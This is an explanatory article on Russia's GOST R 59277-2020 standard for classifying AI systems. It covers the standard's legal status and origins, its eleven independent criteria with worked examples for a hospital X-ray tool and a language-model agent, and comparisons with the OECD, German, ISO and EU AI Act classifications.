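# GOST R 59277-2020: Russia's Standard for Classifying Artificial Intelligence Systems

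## What the standard is and how it came about

GOST R 59277-2020 is a Russian national standard for classifying artificial intelligence systems. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence systems. Classification of artificial intelligence systems". The 16-page document sets out independent criteria, such as the field in which a system works or how autonomous it is, and lists the classes under each. It came into force on 1 March 2021. Russia's national standards are approved by Rosstandart, the Federal Agency on Technical Regulating and Metrology. *GOST R 59277-2020* (2020), the entry in Rosstandart's official catalogue, gives the standard's dates, page count and developers.

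To tell whether the standard is a regulation or part of a certification scheme, in which an independent body confirms that a product meets stated requirements, a reader first needs to know what kind of document a GOST R is.

### What a GOST R is and when it binds

GOST is short for the Russian words for "state standard", and the R marks a standard of the Russian Federation alone, not one shared by several post-Soviet states. Federal Law No. 162-FZ of 29 June 2015 governs these standards. Standartinform's *On Standardization in the Russian Federation* (2015) contains the law with amendments up to December 2020.

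Under Article 2, a national standard sets out general characteristics, rules and principles for anyone to use, and experts in a technical committee must have reviewed it. Its subject may be a product, process, test method or terminology, so a classification scheme qualifies even if it sets no requirements for the systems it classifies. Under Article 9, Rosstandart gives national standards final approval, sets the date they take effect, and can amend or cancel them.

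The first principle in Article 4 is that use is voluntary. The second lists the exceptions: goods for the state defence order, products that protect state secrets or other restricted information, nuclear safety, and a government list of road-safety standards. A hospital AI system that analyses X-rays falls under none of these exceptions.

Outside them, a GOST R can still become binding, most simply through the developer's own declaration. Under Article 26, a maker who publicly declares that a product conforms to a national standard must then apply that standard, and printing its number on the label or in the manual counts as a declaration. Article 27 also lets a legal act refer to a national standard, but the drafters must give the standard's name, number, date of approval and date of entry into force, and attach its text to the draft act. Rosstandart keeps a public list of the standards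 that legal acts cite in this way. It must give the government at least a year's notice before it changes or cancels one of them, and anyone may read them free of charge on its website. Readers can therefore check whether a Russian legal act makes a particular GOST R binding, because the act must name it.

A standard can also become binding through a contract, since a seller who signs a contract that requires the standard must comply with it, whatever the general rule. The law lists the use of standards in state purchasing among its tasks, and the Russian Standardization Institute reports that amendments to Russia's two procurement laws bring standardization law into how buyers describe what they want. Commercial pressure can have much the same effect. Wereva's *Minpromtorg has proposed making GOST standards mandatory for the food industry* (2025), a second-hand summary of reporting by the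 newspaper *Izvestia*, notes that alcoholic drinks cannot get into the large retail chains unless they meet the voluntary standards. It also reports that the Ministry of Industry and Trade has proposed making GOST standards legally mandatory for food producers, which suggests that the standards did not already bind them.

These routes matter less for a classification standard than for one that sets many limits and test procedures. A firm that cites GOST R 59277-2020 in its manual is at most obliged to classify its product correctly under the standard. That obligation has much effect only if another document attaches a consequence to a class, such as extra tests for certain kinds of systems.

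### Technical Committee 164

The committee responsible for the standard was very new when work on it began. Rosstandart created Technical Committee 164 "Artificial Intelligence" (TC 164) with Order No. 1732 of 25 July 2019, and the committee first met on 6 August. Under Russian law, companies, research institutes, associations and state bodies cooperate voluntarily in a technical committee to draft and review the standards of one field. Rosstandart may dissolve a committee that goes a year without proposing a new or revised standard, so a new committee has some reason to fill its work programme quickly.

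The slides of the first meeting, TC 164 (2019), are the best record of its founders' intentions. The chairman was Sergey Garbuk, then of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, and the Russian Venture Company, a state investment fund, ran the secretariat. TC 164 was also to be the Russian counterpart of SC 42, the subcommittee in which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly write AI standards, and would vote there on Russia's behalf. SC 42's parent committee had decided to create it at a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017. TC 164 modelled most of its working groups on SC 42's, with groups for foundational standards, big data, quality and applications. It also had a fifth group, for AI in education, but SC 42 had no group of that name. Slides from Moscow State University (2024) still describe TC 164 as the "mirror" of SC 42, which by then had published 25 standards and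 had 31 more in preparation.

The first meeting's slides also list three obstacles to the use of AI and attribute all of them to gaps in technical regulation. One was a lack of trust. Organizations hesitated to use AI for critical tasks because nobody could guarantee how well a system would work or see how it reached its decisions, and attackers could fool it with specially prepared inputs. Another, which the committee called "metrological", was the lack of a standard procedure for comparing AI systems with one another or with a qualified human operator, which made it hard to estimate a system's practical value. The last was poor interoperability. Developers struggled to fit AI into existing information infrastructure without common data formats or common requirements for training and test data.

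A classification does little by itself about trust or data formats. It has more to offer on measurement, because a comparison between two systems only makes sense if they do roughly the same kind of work. The committee's own first attempt at dividing up the field points the same way. The slides distinguish two types of AI system:

- "Intelligent automated systems" replace a human operator. A qualified person can already do the task satisfactorily, leaving aside how long it takes, and the data are mostly of a kind that human senses can take in, such as images or speech.
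- "Automated systems with elements of artificial intelligence" use AI methods to process information more efficiently. Their data correspond to none of the human senses, or have a great many dimensions, and people are inherently poor at handling them.

In practice, the difference is whether a system can usefully be measured against human performance. Software that looks for forbidden items in airport X-ray images (the committee planned a standard for measuring this) can take the same test as a trained screener. For a program that looks for patterns across thousands of sensor readings, there is no useful human comparison, so its evaluators need some other threshold. Garbuk's later paper, *Decomposition Method of Functional Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, groups functions along the lines of human intelligence, so that those in one class share requirements for how widely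 test conditions should vary. The paper lists GOST R 59277-2020 in its references.

The committee also considered certification, but as part of the work of its group on quality. A diagram of that work in the slides shows an AI technology and a qualified operator processing the same test data. The results are compared with the quality requirements, and the technology receives a certificate if it meets them. The classification went to the group on foundational standards, whose first task was to unify terminology. The committee knew from its first day how a voluntary standard can become binding, because another slide summarizes American practice, in which mostly private bodies write standards by consensus and federal agencies then build these voluntary standards into regulations and encourage their use in public purchasing.

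### From the plan to the published text

The slides list a project in the foundational group called "Intelligent data-processing technologies. Classification", due in December 2020 and assigned to the "research institute of certification". This is almost certainly the origin of GOST R 59277-2020, since the institute's name, the due date and the subject all match. The title later changed from "technologies" to "systems". This matters because a technology such as a neural network can be part of very different systems, so a scheme for classifying technologies does not automatically work for systems.

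The same institute had two more projects due that month, one on ways of ensuring trust in AI systems and one on interactive electronic technical manuals that use AI and augmented reality. The manuals project became the next standard in number, Rosstandart's *GOST R 59278-2020* (2020), which has the same effective date as the classification standard, 1 March 2021.

The standard also seems to have been a Russian project from the start. The slides list sixteen documents that SC 42 was preparing or had finished, and none is about classifying AI systems. The closest, a standard on AI concepts and terminology, was then a working draft due in March 2021, the month the Russian classification took effect. The drafters therefore fixed their classes before the international committee had settled its vocabulary. For their own vocabulary, they could turn to older documents. The catalogue entry lists ten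 normative references, which a reader needs in order to apply the standard. Nine are earlier standards, the oldest of which dates from 1990 and defines the terms of automated systems. The tenth is OKVED 2, Russia's official classifier of economic activities.

OKVED 2 is also a classification, but it has a different legal standing because it is an "all-Russian classifier". Under the law on standardization, these classifiers are a separate kind of document and are compulsory in state information systems and in data exchange between government departments. GOST R 59277-2020 is an ordinary national standard, so that rule does not apply to it.

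VNIIS (the All-Russian Research Institute of Certification) and TVportal, a limited liability company, developed the finished text. The 2020 in the standard's number is the year of approval, and the catalogue gives 18 January 2021 as the date of the latest printing. The catalogue entry also lists Order No. 1615 of 1 July 2022, with which Rosstandart assigned the standard to TC 164 sixteen months after it had come into force. This order can easily be mistaken for the approval.

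The closest thing to a published rationale for the scheme is Vyacheslav Kukshev's *Classification of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2020 article in the Russian journal *Economic Strategies*. Kukshev argues that the spread of AI into public administration, industry, medicine and the military had raised unanswered questions about what AI is and how to classify it. He wants a classification to help understand AI's part in the digital economy and to keep pace with the rapid growth of international standards for AI and for "knowledge-based systems", in which he includes expert systems, neural systems and the industrial internet. His references include a 2019 report on AI by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and OKVED, which the standard also draws on.

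There is little evidence that Kukshev's article gives the drafters' own explanation. His author page doesn't link him to VNIIS or TVportal. The article and the standard both refer to the country's main classifier of economic activities, but that doesn't establish a connection. The page does show his interest in international information standards, which a companion article from 2020 discusses as the basis of a single digital space. At most, his article shows that people in Russian standardization circles argued in 2020 for classifying AI for the sake of order and compatibility. Its abstract doesn't mention controlling risk.

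### Scope and present status

According to the scope clause reproduced in the catalogue, the standard establishes a classification of AI systems. It is intended for "theoretical and practical activity" in classifying such systems, specifically developing the classification further, assigning particular AI systems to classes, and applying the classification in standardization. The clause adds that the scheme reflects the main features of AI systems for solving applied problems and helps determine the directions in which to standardize them.

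This summary contains nothing about regulation or certification. One of the standard's two developers has "certification" in its name, which may have encouraged the idea that the standard is a certification tool. Judging by the wording of its scope, the standard is mainly for people who write other standards. They could use its classes to see which kinds of system already have standards and which do not.

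Rosstandart now emphasizes testing AI more than classifying it. The agency's head, Anton Shalaev, said in an August 2026 interview with Rossiyskaya Gazeta (*Head of Rosstandart Shalaev*, 2026) that it standardizes methods of testing AI, not the technologies themselves. Classification is at best a preliminary step that groups systems that might share a test.

The standard nevertheless remains in use. Rosstandart's catalogue lists it as "in force", with no amendment or replacement. *Actual Aspects of Classification and Quality Control* (Savenkova and Zamula, 2026), an article on AI in food production, treats the standard as current and takes its definition of AI from clause 3.18. That clause defines AI as a set of technological solutions that makes it possible to imitate human cognitive functions and to achieve results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work on specific practical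 data-processing tasks. The definition still compares AI with humans, as the committee did at its first meeting. The article calls it the "legal definition" of AI, which overstates the standard's authority, because under the law on standardization a definition in a voluntary standard is not binding until a legal act, a contract or a manufacturer's own declaration adopts it.

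## The criteria and how to apply them

The criteria in GOST R 59277-2020 are independent, so a system gets a class under each one and ends up with a profile of several classes. Many other classifications are trees, like the one in zoology, where each species has only one place.

The expertise centre of Russia's federal AI project published a summary of the standard in 2021 that names eleven criteria. They are type of activity, structure of knowledge, control-loop functions, safety, confidentiality, degree of automation, information-processing methods, integration and interoperability, complexity, architecture, and specialization. (A control loop is the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting by which something is controlled.)

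In a tree classification, the drafters must decide which difference matters most and put it at the top. If they chose the field of use, image-recognition systems would be split among medicine, industry and transport, and anyone writing a standard for image recognition would have to find them in each branch. With independent criteria, that person can select systems by processing method and ignore the field. The drawback is the number of combinations, since eleven criteria with only three classes each would allow 3¹¹, or 177,147, profiles. Nobody could write requirements for each, so anyone basing a standard on the scheme has to pick the one or two criteria that matter for its purpose.

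Because the criteria are independent, the scheme is also easy to extend, which is one of the purposes given in the standard's scope clause. Adding a twelfth criterion or subdividing a class would leave the existing classes unchanged, whereas adding a level in the middle of a hierarchical scheme would move every class below it.

Published accounts contain much less about the classes than about the criteria. Savenkova and Zamula (2026), in *Actual aspects of classification and quality control of artificial intelligence systems*, quote only class 4.4, for AI systems used in industry. For the other classes, a reader has to rely on the names of the criteria and on older terminology. The most useful source for that terminology is *GOST 34.003-90* (1990), the Soviet standard of terms for automated systems, which is one of the normative references. It does not define the classes of the 2020 standard,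 but its definitions help to distinguish criteria that sound alike.

### Type of activity

The type of activity criterion sorts systems by the part of the economy where they are used. Savenkova and Zamula don't say which criterion class 4.4 belongs to, but it is probably this one. They propose a finer classification for food companies, which could use it to compare the quality of available AI solutions and choose between them. The finer classification adds an OKVED 2 activity code to the class number.

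OKVED 2 codes get longer as the activity gets narrower, from two digits for a broad class to six for the most specific kind of work. Food production is class 10, which gives codes such as these:

- 4.4–10: the food industry as a whole
- 4.4–10.7: bakery and flour confectionery
- 4.4–10.71: bread, and cakes with a short shelf life
- 4.4–10.72: rusks, biscuits and long-life cakes

Only the "4.4" comes from the standard. The two researchers proposed the rest, which is a fair example of how one industry can refine the scheme without changing the classes that others use.

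The proposed food classifier is less convincing as a way to compare products, because its codes describe the user's business, not what the software does. Savenkova and Zamula divide food production into thirteen steps, from studying consumer preferences to delivery, and describe uses of AI throughout. In a bakery, a program that forecasts demand, a camera that spots damaged packaging and a model that chooses machine settings would all have the code 4.4–10.7. The same camera in a dairy would have the code 4.4–10.5. A company comparing packaging cameras would have to search code by code, unless it also sorted the systems by another criterion, such as processing method. The standard allows this, but the proposed classifier uses only one criterion.

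The proposed table sorts systems by "field of application", so a system's code depends on the user's industry rather than the developer's. A forecasting program that a software company develops for a bakery is classified under the bakery's business. A product sold in several industries therefore has several codes.

### Control-loop functions and degree of automation

*GOST 34.003-90* distinguishes these two criteria, which are easy to confuse because both seem to concern how much a system does by itself. In its section on industrial process control, a system performing a "control function" obtains information about the state of the equipment, assesses it, chooses an action and carries it out. A system performing an "information function" obtains and processes the information, then passes it to staff or to another system. An "auxiliary function" concerns the state of the control system itself,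 as when a controller checks its own sensors.

The human role is a separate matter. In "dialogue mode", a person steers how a task is solved by changing its conditions, or the order in which the system works, in response to what the system displays. In "non-automated mode", a person performs the function alone.

A system can be fully automatic without controlling anything. For example, a program that only displays a furnace's temperature has an informational function, even if it runs without human help. A program that chooses a new fuel setting and applies it after an operator approves has a control function, but it is less automated than the display program.

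The degree of automation also depends on what counts as part of the system. *GOST 34.003-90* defines an automated system as staff together with the tools that automate their work. Savenkova and Zamula treat an AI system as a technical system that uses AI technologies, which leaves out the people. A program can do its own step without help while the larger system, including the person who acts on the result, is only partly automated. Two assessors could therefore assign different degrees of automation to the same installation and both be correct, because they included different things in the system.

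The 1990 vocabulary also excludes systems for manufacturing, assembling or transporting products, so it suits a program that advises a factory better than a robot that packs boxes there. Russia now has a newer vocabulary, *GOST R 71476-2024* (2024), its version of the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. It has its own levels of autonomy and took effect in January 2025, nearly four years after the classification did.

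### Safety and confidentiality

Safety is about the harm a system could do, and confidentiality is about who may see its information. A program that runs a dam on public weather data could kill people if it failed, yet might hold no secrets. A program that sorts personnel files is unlikely to injure anyone, but most people should not see the files.

The two criteria are harder to separate in Russian than in English, because *bezopasnost* means both "safety" and "security". If the drafters meant security, the criteria overlap, since keeping data from outsiders is part of securing a system. Only the class definitions could settle which meaning they intended. Until an assessor has checked them, it is risky to treat the safety criterion as a measure of danger to people.

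### Complexity, architecture and integration

Complexity concerns how many parts or functions a system has, and architecture concerns how they fit together. Ten programs that pass a file down a chain may be as complex as ten that report to a central coordinator, but their architecture is different. Engineers also use "architecture" for the internal layout of a neural network, which probably belongs under information-processing methods in this scheme.

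Complexity is the harder of the two to define. *GOST 34.003-90* calls a function "simple" if it can't be divided into other functions of the system, and "compound" if it combines two or more simple ones. It also allows all the functions of a system to count as one compound function. The system's outer boundary is just as flexible. Two linked systems form a single "integrated" system when one depends on the other's results closely enough that they can be regarded as a whole. A hospital's image archive and the program that reads its images could be two fairly simple systems or one complex system.

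Integration and interoperability concern a system's links with other systems. The 1990 standard's term for this is "compatibility", and it covers much more than file formats:

- technical: the hardware of the systems can interact
- software: programs from one system can run in the other
- organizational: the staff on both sides follow consistent rules
- linguistic: staff can use the same language to communicate with both systems
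- metrological: measurements from one system are accurate enough for the other to use

The metrological kind is easy to overlook. A program may open files from an old scanner but still give poor results because the images are too coarse for it.

### Knowledge, methods and specialization

Structure of knowledge concerns how a system stores what it knows, such as in rules written by experts or numerical weights learned from data. Information-processing methods concern how the system gets from its input to a result. Particular structures and methods often occur together, but not always, since a program can learn from examples and store what it has learned as readable rules.

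The standard defines AI broadly. The cognitive functions that AI imitates under this definition include self-learning, the search for solutions without a preset algorithm, and "insight". The definition also counts infrastructure, software and data-processing services as parts of the technology, so an assessor should consider these as well as the trained model.

Specialization concerns the range of tasks a system is suitable for. It differs from type of activity, since a translation program may be highly specialized and still be useful in every industry.

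### An X-ray tool in a hospital

In this example, a program examines chest X-rays and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist looks at every image, marked or not, and writes the diagnosis. Class 4.4 doesn't apply because a hospital is not an industrial plant. The table therefore describes the tool in ordinary words instead of official class names. The last column gives a change that would alter the answer.

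| Criterion | The X-ray tool | What would alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | Health care | A factory uses a similar tool to find cracks in metal parts (class 4.4) |
| Structure of knowledge | Numerical weights learned from labelled images | The developer adds written medical rules |
| Control-loop functions | Informational: it passes findings to the radiologist | The tool orders follow-up scans itself |
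| Safety | A missed tumour could delay treatment | Researchers run the tool only on old images |
| Confidentiality | It handles patients' medical data | The hospital removes everything that identifies a patient |
| Degree of automation | Partial: a radiologist reviews every image | The hospital lets the tool clear normal images alone |
| Information-processing methods | Image recognition by machine learning | The tool also drafts the written report |
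| Integration and interoperability | It takes images directly from the hospital archive | Staff load the images by hand |
| Complexity | Low: one main function | The developer adds scheduling and billing |
| Architecture | One program on a hospital server | The program runs partly on the developer's servers |
| Specialization | Narrow: chest X-rays only | The developer extends it to every type of scan |

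A hospital can change the tool's confidentiality, integration and degree of automation without new software, simply by changing its own routine, so two hospitals with the same product can end up with different profiles. If a developer prints a classification in the manual, some of the entries will hold only for the use the developer expects.

The entry for automation also depends on which activity is classified. Under *GOST 34.003-90*, marking an image is a "task", a set of automatic actions that leads to a result of a given kind. The table instead classifies diagnosis, a wider function that the program shares with the radiologist. An assessor who looked only at the marking would call the tool fully automatic. Whether the two work in dialogue mode depends on whether the radiologist steers the solution, for example by adjusting the program's sensitivity and running it again, rather than just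 glancing at the marks.

Medical devices have their own rules and risk scale, which the safety entry does not replace. The Ministry of Health's Order No. 686n of July 2020 puts medical AI software in the third class, for high-risk software.

### A language model used as an agent

General-purpose language models are harder to classify. A single model, trained on a huge range of text, can translate, summarize and write programs. When it works as an agent, it also operates other software, for example to search files, run code or send messages, and it chooses each step based on the last result. The classification below is an independent analysis with no official standing.

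Classifications by structure of knowledge and information-processing methods vary least between deployments. The model's knowledge takes the form of learned numerical weights, and it processes text by machine learning. But this may not describe the whole system. If a company connects the agent to a product database and a set of fixed rules, it adds other forms of knowledge and also changes the system's complexity and architecture.

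The "type of activity" criterion has no single answer. A bakery might use the agent to plan its orders, which would give it the code 4.4–10.7 in Savenkova and Zamula's scheme, while a hospital uses the same model to draft letters. A list of every field in which people use the model would be accurate, but so long that a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

The degree of automation can change within minutes. A user may approve each of an agent's commands at first and then let it work through a list alone, with the same model and the same task. Control-loop functions depend on the tools the user connects. An agent that can only read a furnace's sensors has an informational function, but with access to the fuel valve it can carry out the whole loop. Safety and confidentiality depend largely on what the agent can change and which data it can reach.

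Specialization depends on whether the assessor is looking at the model or at the product built on it. A language model is general, but an agent that uses it with instructions to answer only questions about train times is specialized. The model keeps its other abilities, and a persistent user may find a way to reach them. *GOST 34.003-90* distinguishes general software, which developers wrote without a particular system in mind, from special software, which they wrote for that system. By this definition, the language model is general software, while the instructions and the connections to other programs are special software and supply most of the specialization. The X-ray tool can't be divided this way because its developer built all of it for one job.

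The most workable solution is to classify each deployment, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and place of use. Most of the criteria then have a definite answer again. For automation, it makes sense to record the highest degree that the permissions allow, because nobody can predict how carefully a user will check each step. This approach adds paperwork, since a company with fifty different agents would need fifty profiles and would have to revise a profile whenever somebody changed that agent's permissions.

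A single profile still describes an agent only roughly if the agent does several kinds of work. An agent that reads an invoice, notices a mistake and writes to the supplier can fail at each task in a different way, and testing one task reveals little about the others. The classes of functions that Garbuk proposes would let testers choose which conditions to vary for each kind of work. These might be print quality and page layout for reading invoices, and the language and the tone of earlier messages for writing to suppliers.

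Garbuk knew the existing scheme and still saw a need for another, which suggests that classes for whole systems are too coarse for designing tests. His alternative has a weakness for language models, because its classes follow human intelligence. A language model can manage a task that most people find hard but fail at one they find easy.

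## How the scheme compares with international classifications

Some classifications describe what an AI system is, while others set legal duties for its developer or user based on the harm it could cause. Descriptive classes need not change when the law does, because they don't depend on legal duties for their existence as risk tiers do.

In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems for governance and found three basic designs. A Switch is a yes-or-no test of whether something counts as AI. A Ladder ranks systems by the ethical risks they pose. A Matrix sorts them along several dimensions, such as context, input data and type of model. GOST R 59277-2020 is a descriptive Matrix. Its eleven classes don't add up to a score, and no profile ranks above another. The standard is also loosely connected to earlier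 international work, since its normative references include the Russian version of an ISO and IEC technical report on classifying ordinary software.

Mökander and colleagues say a classification should be fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. This scheme was meant to help people plan standards, so its lack of a ranking isn't a defect in itself. It becomes a problem when someone uses the scheme to decide how closely to supervise a system.

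### The safety criterion

If the safety classes measure possible harm, a system's profile includes something like a risk rating. The standard attaches no duties to this rating, but if a ministry did, the safety criterion would work as a small set of risk tiers within the multi-criteria classification.

Even then, the independence of the criteria would make the scheme hard to use as a risk classification, which treats a system's characteristics as evidence of how much harm it could do. Mökander and colleagues give three that often matter: how complete and accurate the system's knowledge of its environment is, whether it can alter its own control structure, and whether its goals are known and stable. When the criteria are independent, a high degree of automation does not by itself put a system in a stricter safety class.

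It is also unclear whether the classes measure harm, because the Russian word for "safety" can equally mean "security". One of the normative references listed in Rosstandart's catalogue, GOST R 53114-2008, defines information security terms for organizations. This is weak evidence for the "security" reading, since the standard may use those terms only for its confidentiality criterion.

### The OECD framework

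The scheme's closest foreign relative is the Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, which the OECD (2022) published a year after the Russian standard took effect. It is also a Matrix, but its intended users are policy makers and regulators. It has five dimensions:

- People & Planet: who uses the system, whom it affects, and what it could do to their rights, well-being and jobs
- Economic Context: the sector, the business function, and how critical and widespread the system is
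- Data & Input: where the data come from, who has rights over them, and how good they are
- AI Model: what type of model it is, and how developers built it
- Task & Output: what the system does and how independently it acts

The OECD phrases each criterion as a question in its summary of the framework. The table below pairs each Russian criterion with the closest OECD question.

| GOST R 59277-2020 | Nearest OECD criterion | How they differ |
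|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | Industrial sector | The OECD adds the business function, such as sales, and whether the use is commercial |
| Structure of knowledge | Model type: symbolic, statistical or hybrid | A close match |
| Control-loop functions | Tasks of the system | The OECD's tasks include recognition and forecasting, with no general split between informing and controlling |
| Safety | Critical functions; human rights | The OECD covers harm to essential services and to basic rights, including safety |
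| Confidentiality | Rights and identifiability | The OECD distinguishes proprietary, public and personal data, and degrees of anonymity |
| Degree of automation | Action autonomy | Both concern the human role |
| Information-processing methods | Model-building; core application area | The OECD separates how a model learns from what it is for |
| Integration and interoperability | Format of data | The OECD covers standard formats, but not links between whole systems |
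| Complexity | Single or multiple models | The OECD counts only models |
| Architecture | Central or federated learning | The OECD covers only where training takes place |
| Specialization | Universal, customisable or tailored model | The OECD's question is about the model, not the range of tasks |

The Russian scheme is stronger on engineering. An engineer connecting a program to a hospital's archive or a furnace would learn more from a GOST profile than from an international classification.

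The scheme's largest gap is that none of its eleven criteria covers the users' skill, the people affected, or whether those people can opt out or challenge a result. Suppose one clinic gives the X-ray tool to an experienced radiologist and another gives it to a junior doctor with no training in chest images. A person reviews every image in both clinics, so the degree of automation is the same, but the junior doctor is much less likely to notice the program's mistakes. The OECD's criterion for user competency would distinguish the two cases.

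The other gap is data. A developer might train the tool only on images of adults and then sell it to a children's hospital. Its structure of knowledge would still be described as "numerical weights learned from labelled images", which is accurate but doesn't show that the training images included no children. The OECD's criteria include whether the sample is large enough, representative and complete, who or what collected the data, and whether the data change over time.

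The OECD also distinguishes AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field". The criteria for data, model and task apply to both, while those for people and economic context apply mainly in the field. A GOST profile could be divided in a similar way, with the developer filling in the structure of knowledge and the processing methods, and the hospital that deploys the system filling in the degree of automation and confidentiality.

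The OECD framework is closer to a risk classification than the Russian standard because it includes questions about rights and essential services, but neither has risk tiers. The OECD describes its framework as a baseline for later work on risk assessment and incident reporting.

More criteria don't guarantee better classifications, because people have to apply them. *Classifying AI Systems*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports a survey experiment in which the better frameworks more than doubled the share of consistent and accurate answers compared with the worst. People also did significantly worse without a summary of the dimensions in front of them. The OECD's table of questions is this kind of aid, and Russian assessors would probably benefit from one too.

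### Levels of automation in two Russian standards

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts and terms, has a numbered scale for the human role:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0. No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| 1. Assistance | The system assists an operator |
| 2. Partial automation | Some sub-functions are fully automatic, but an outside agent stays in control |
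| 3. Conditional automation | The system keeps up a specific task while an outside agent stands ready to take over |
| 4. High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5. Full automation | The system performs its whole mission without outside intervention |
| 6. Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or intended field of use without outside intervention, control or oversight |

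Only level 6 counts as autonomy, so a car that can drive itself anywhere but cannot choose its own purpose is level 5. The X-ray tool fits level 1 because it assists a radiologist, but it also fits level 2 because marking images is a fully automatic sub-function under the radiologist's control. If the hospital let the tool clear normal images on its own, it would move to level 4.

Russia's version of this standard, *GOST R 71476-2024*, is a modified adoption, so its wording can differ from the international text. Neither it nor *GOST R 59277-2020* lists the other among its normative references. The only Russian standard that *GOST R 71476-2024* lists there concerns IT service management. Its developers, Moscow State University and the Institute of the Information Society, also differ from those of the 2020 classification.

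GOST R 59277-2020 and the Russian version of ISO/IEC 22989 probably define AI differently. GOST R 59277-2020 requires results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and it does not mention human performance. If the Russian version keeps this wording, a translation program that works much worse than a human translator would be an AI system under that version but arguably not under GOST R 59277-2020.

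A shared word also would not prove that the automation classes match. Korolev and Ryazanov point out in *Modern approaches to understanding the autonomy of technical systems* that Russian articles use the word "autonomous" for several English terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "unmanned". A system that a Russian engineer calls autonomous could therefore be at level 3 or level 5. For now, it is safest to treat the two scales as separate and to state which one a class comes from.

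ISO is also preparing two amendments to the international text (ISO, 2022). Neither will become part of the Russian standard unless Rosstandart adopts it.

### Methods, capabilities and criticality

The AI-MC² Grid, a German scheme from 2021, combines description and risk in one classification with three axes. The first is a system's methods, grouped into four families: problem solving and planning, knowledge representation and reasoning, machine learning, and hybrids of these. The second is its capabilities: sensing, processing and understanding, acting, and communicating. The third is its criticality, on a five-level scale from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Automatic shopping recommendations are at level 1 and need no special regulation, while autonomous weapons are at level 5, where the commission recommends a partial or complete ban.

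The grid's own example is software that recognizes traffic signs. The method (a neural network) and the capability (understanding images) are the same in a refuse lorry, where the software only assists the driver, and in a self-driving car, but criticality is much higher in the car, at level 4. Criticality therefore can't be predicted from method and capability, which is a good reason to keep it as a separate axis. The grid also puts AI-based medical diagnostics at level 4, where the recommended duties include third-party certification and publication of the algorithms.

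The designers also classify a complex system one part at a time. In a program that settles insurance claims for dented cars, evaluating the case and paying the claim are at level 3, and the other steps are at level 2. A GOST user could profile the invoice-reading agent step by step the same way.

Taras Holoyad of Germany's Federal Network Agency took the descriptive half of this approach to the European standards bodies. Holoyad's *Proposal for a Common Classification of AI Systems* presents methods and capabilities as a basis for European regulation and for unambiguous testing and certification requirements. SC 42 is now working on a similar project, which ISO/IEC (2023) registered in August 2023 as ISO/IEC 42102, a "taxonomy" for guidance on classifying AI systems. The draft now has a more modest title, "Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities", and offers "descriptors".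 The change suits modern systems because a developer can attach several descriptors to one product without choosing a single class.

The draft is close to the grid, judging by the contents list from DIN (2026), the German standards institute. Its method families are traditional AI, symbolic AI, machine learning and hybrid AI. The capabilities again cover the senses, knowledge, action and communication, with a new group for "emergent behaviour" that includes creativity, explanation and generative AI. The draft applies these categories to its main example, a humanoid football robot. It drops criticality as a dimension, so it is purely descriptive, like the Russian standard. It is much narrower than that standard, with no dimension for confidentiality or degree of automation.

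It is still a draft. It reached the enquiry stage on 13 April 2026, and the latest stage listed in ISO's catalogue is 40.20, the start of a twelve-week ballot among ISO's members (ISO/IEC, 2026).

### A taxonomy of information

ISO/IEC 12792:2025 classifies information about AI systems rather than the systems themselves, so it doesn't compete with these schemes, even though its title contains "taxonomy" and "AI systems". iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a standards catalogue, describes it as a taxonomy of "information elements" that helps people work out what they need to know about a system and what they should disclose.

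Russia's version, GOST R 72515-2026, has been in force since 1 May 2026. *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (Institute of the Information Society, 2026) describes its contents. The standard has separate chapters on information about a system's context, the system itself, its model and its datasets. Transparency here means that the people concerned can get adequate information, for example a customer deciding whether a product suits their situation or an auditor checking compliance.

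This fills part of the gap found in the OECD comparison. A developer could report the origin of the X-ray tool's training images under the dataset chapter and the tool's eleven GOST classes under the system chapter. The standard still wouldn't rank the tool by risk or make a dangerous system safer, although good documentation makes the danger easier to see.

### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act is a Ladder. As Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, explain, the strictness of its rules depends on the potential risk:

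- Prohibited: certain practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation of behaviour
- High-risk: legal, but with duties such as risk management, data quality checks and human oversight
- Limited risk: mainly a duty to inform people, for example that they are talking to a chatbot
- Minimal risk: everything else, with no special duties attached to the tier

The Act's first prohibitions began to apply in February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

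The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban had taken effect. The ban moved these apps into the prohibited tier without any change to their software, and their GOST profiles would have stayed the same.

The Act's tiers aren't always easy to assign, either. While the law was still a draft, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) sorted more than 100 business systems into them to find out where companies would be unsure which tier applied.

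The X-ray tool is fairly clearly a high-risk system, not a prohibited practice. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws and those laws require an outside body to assess it. One of these laws, the Medical Device Regulation, puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires outside assessment. The high-risk rules apply to the tool from 2028.

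A system's GOST profile helps indicate its risk tier under the EU AI Act but isn't enough to determine it. For example, the "health care" category also covers a program that plans nurses' shifts, which isn't a medical device. Partial automation doesn't lower a medical device's tier, because the Act's exemption for systems that only do preparatory work applies to its listed uses, not to products such as medical devices.

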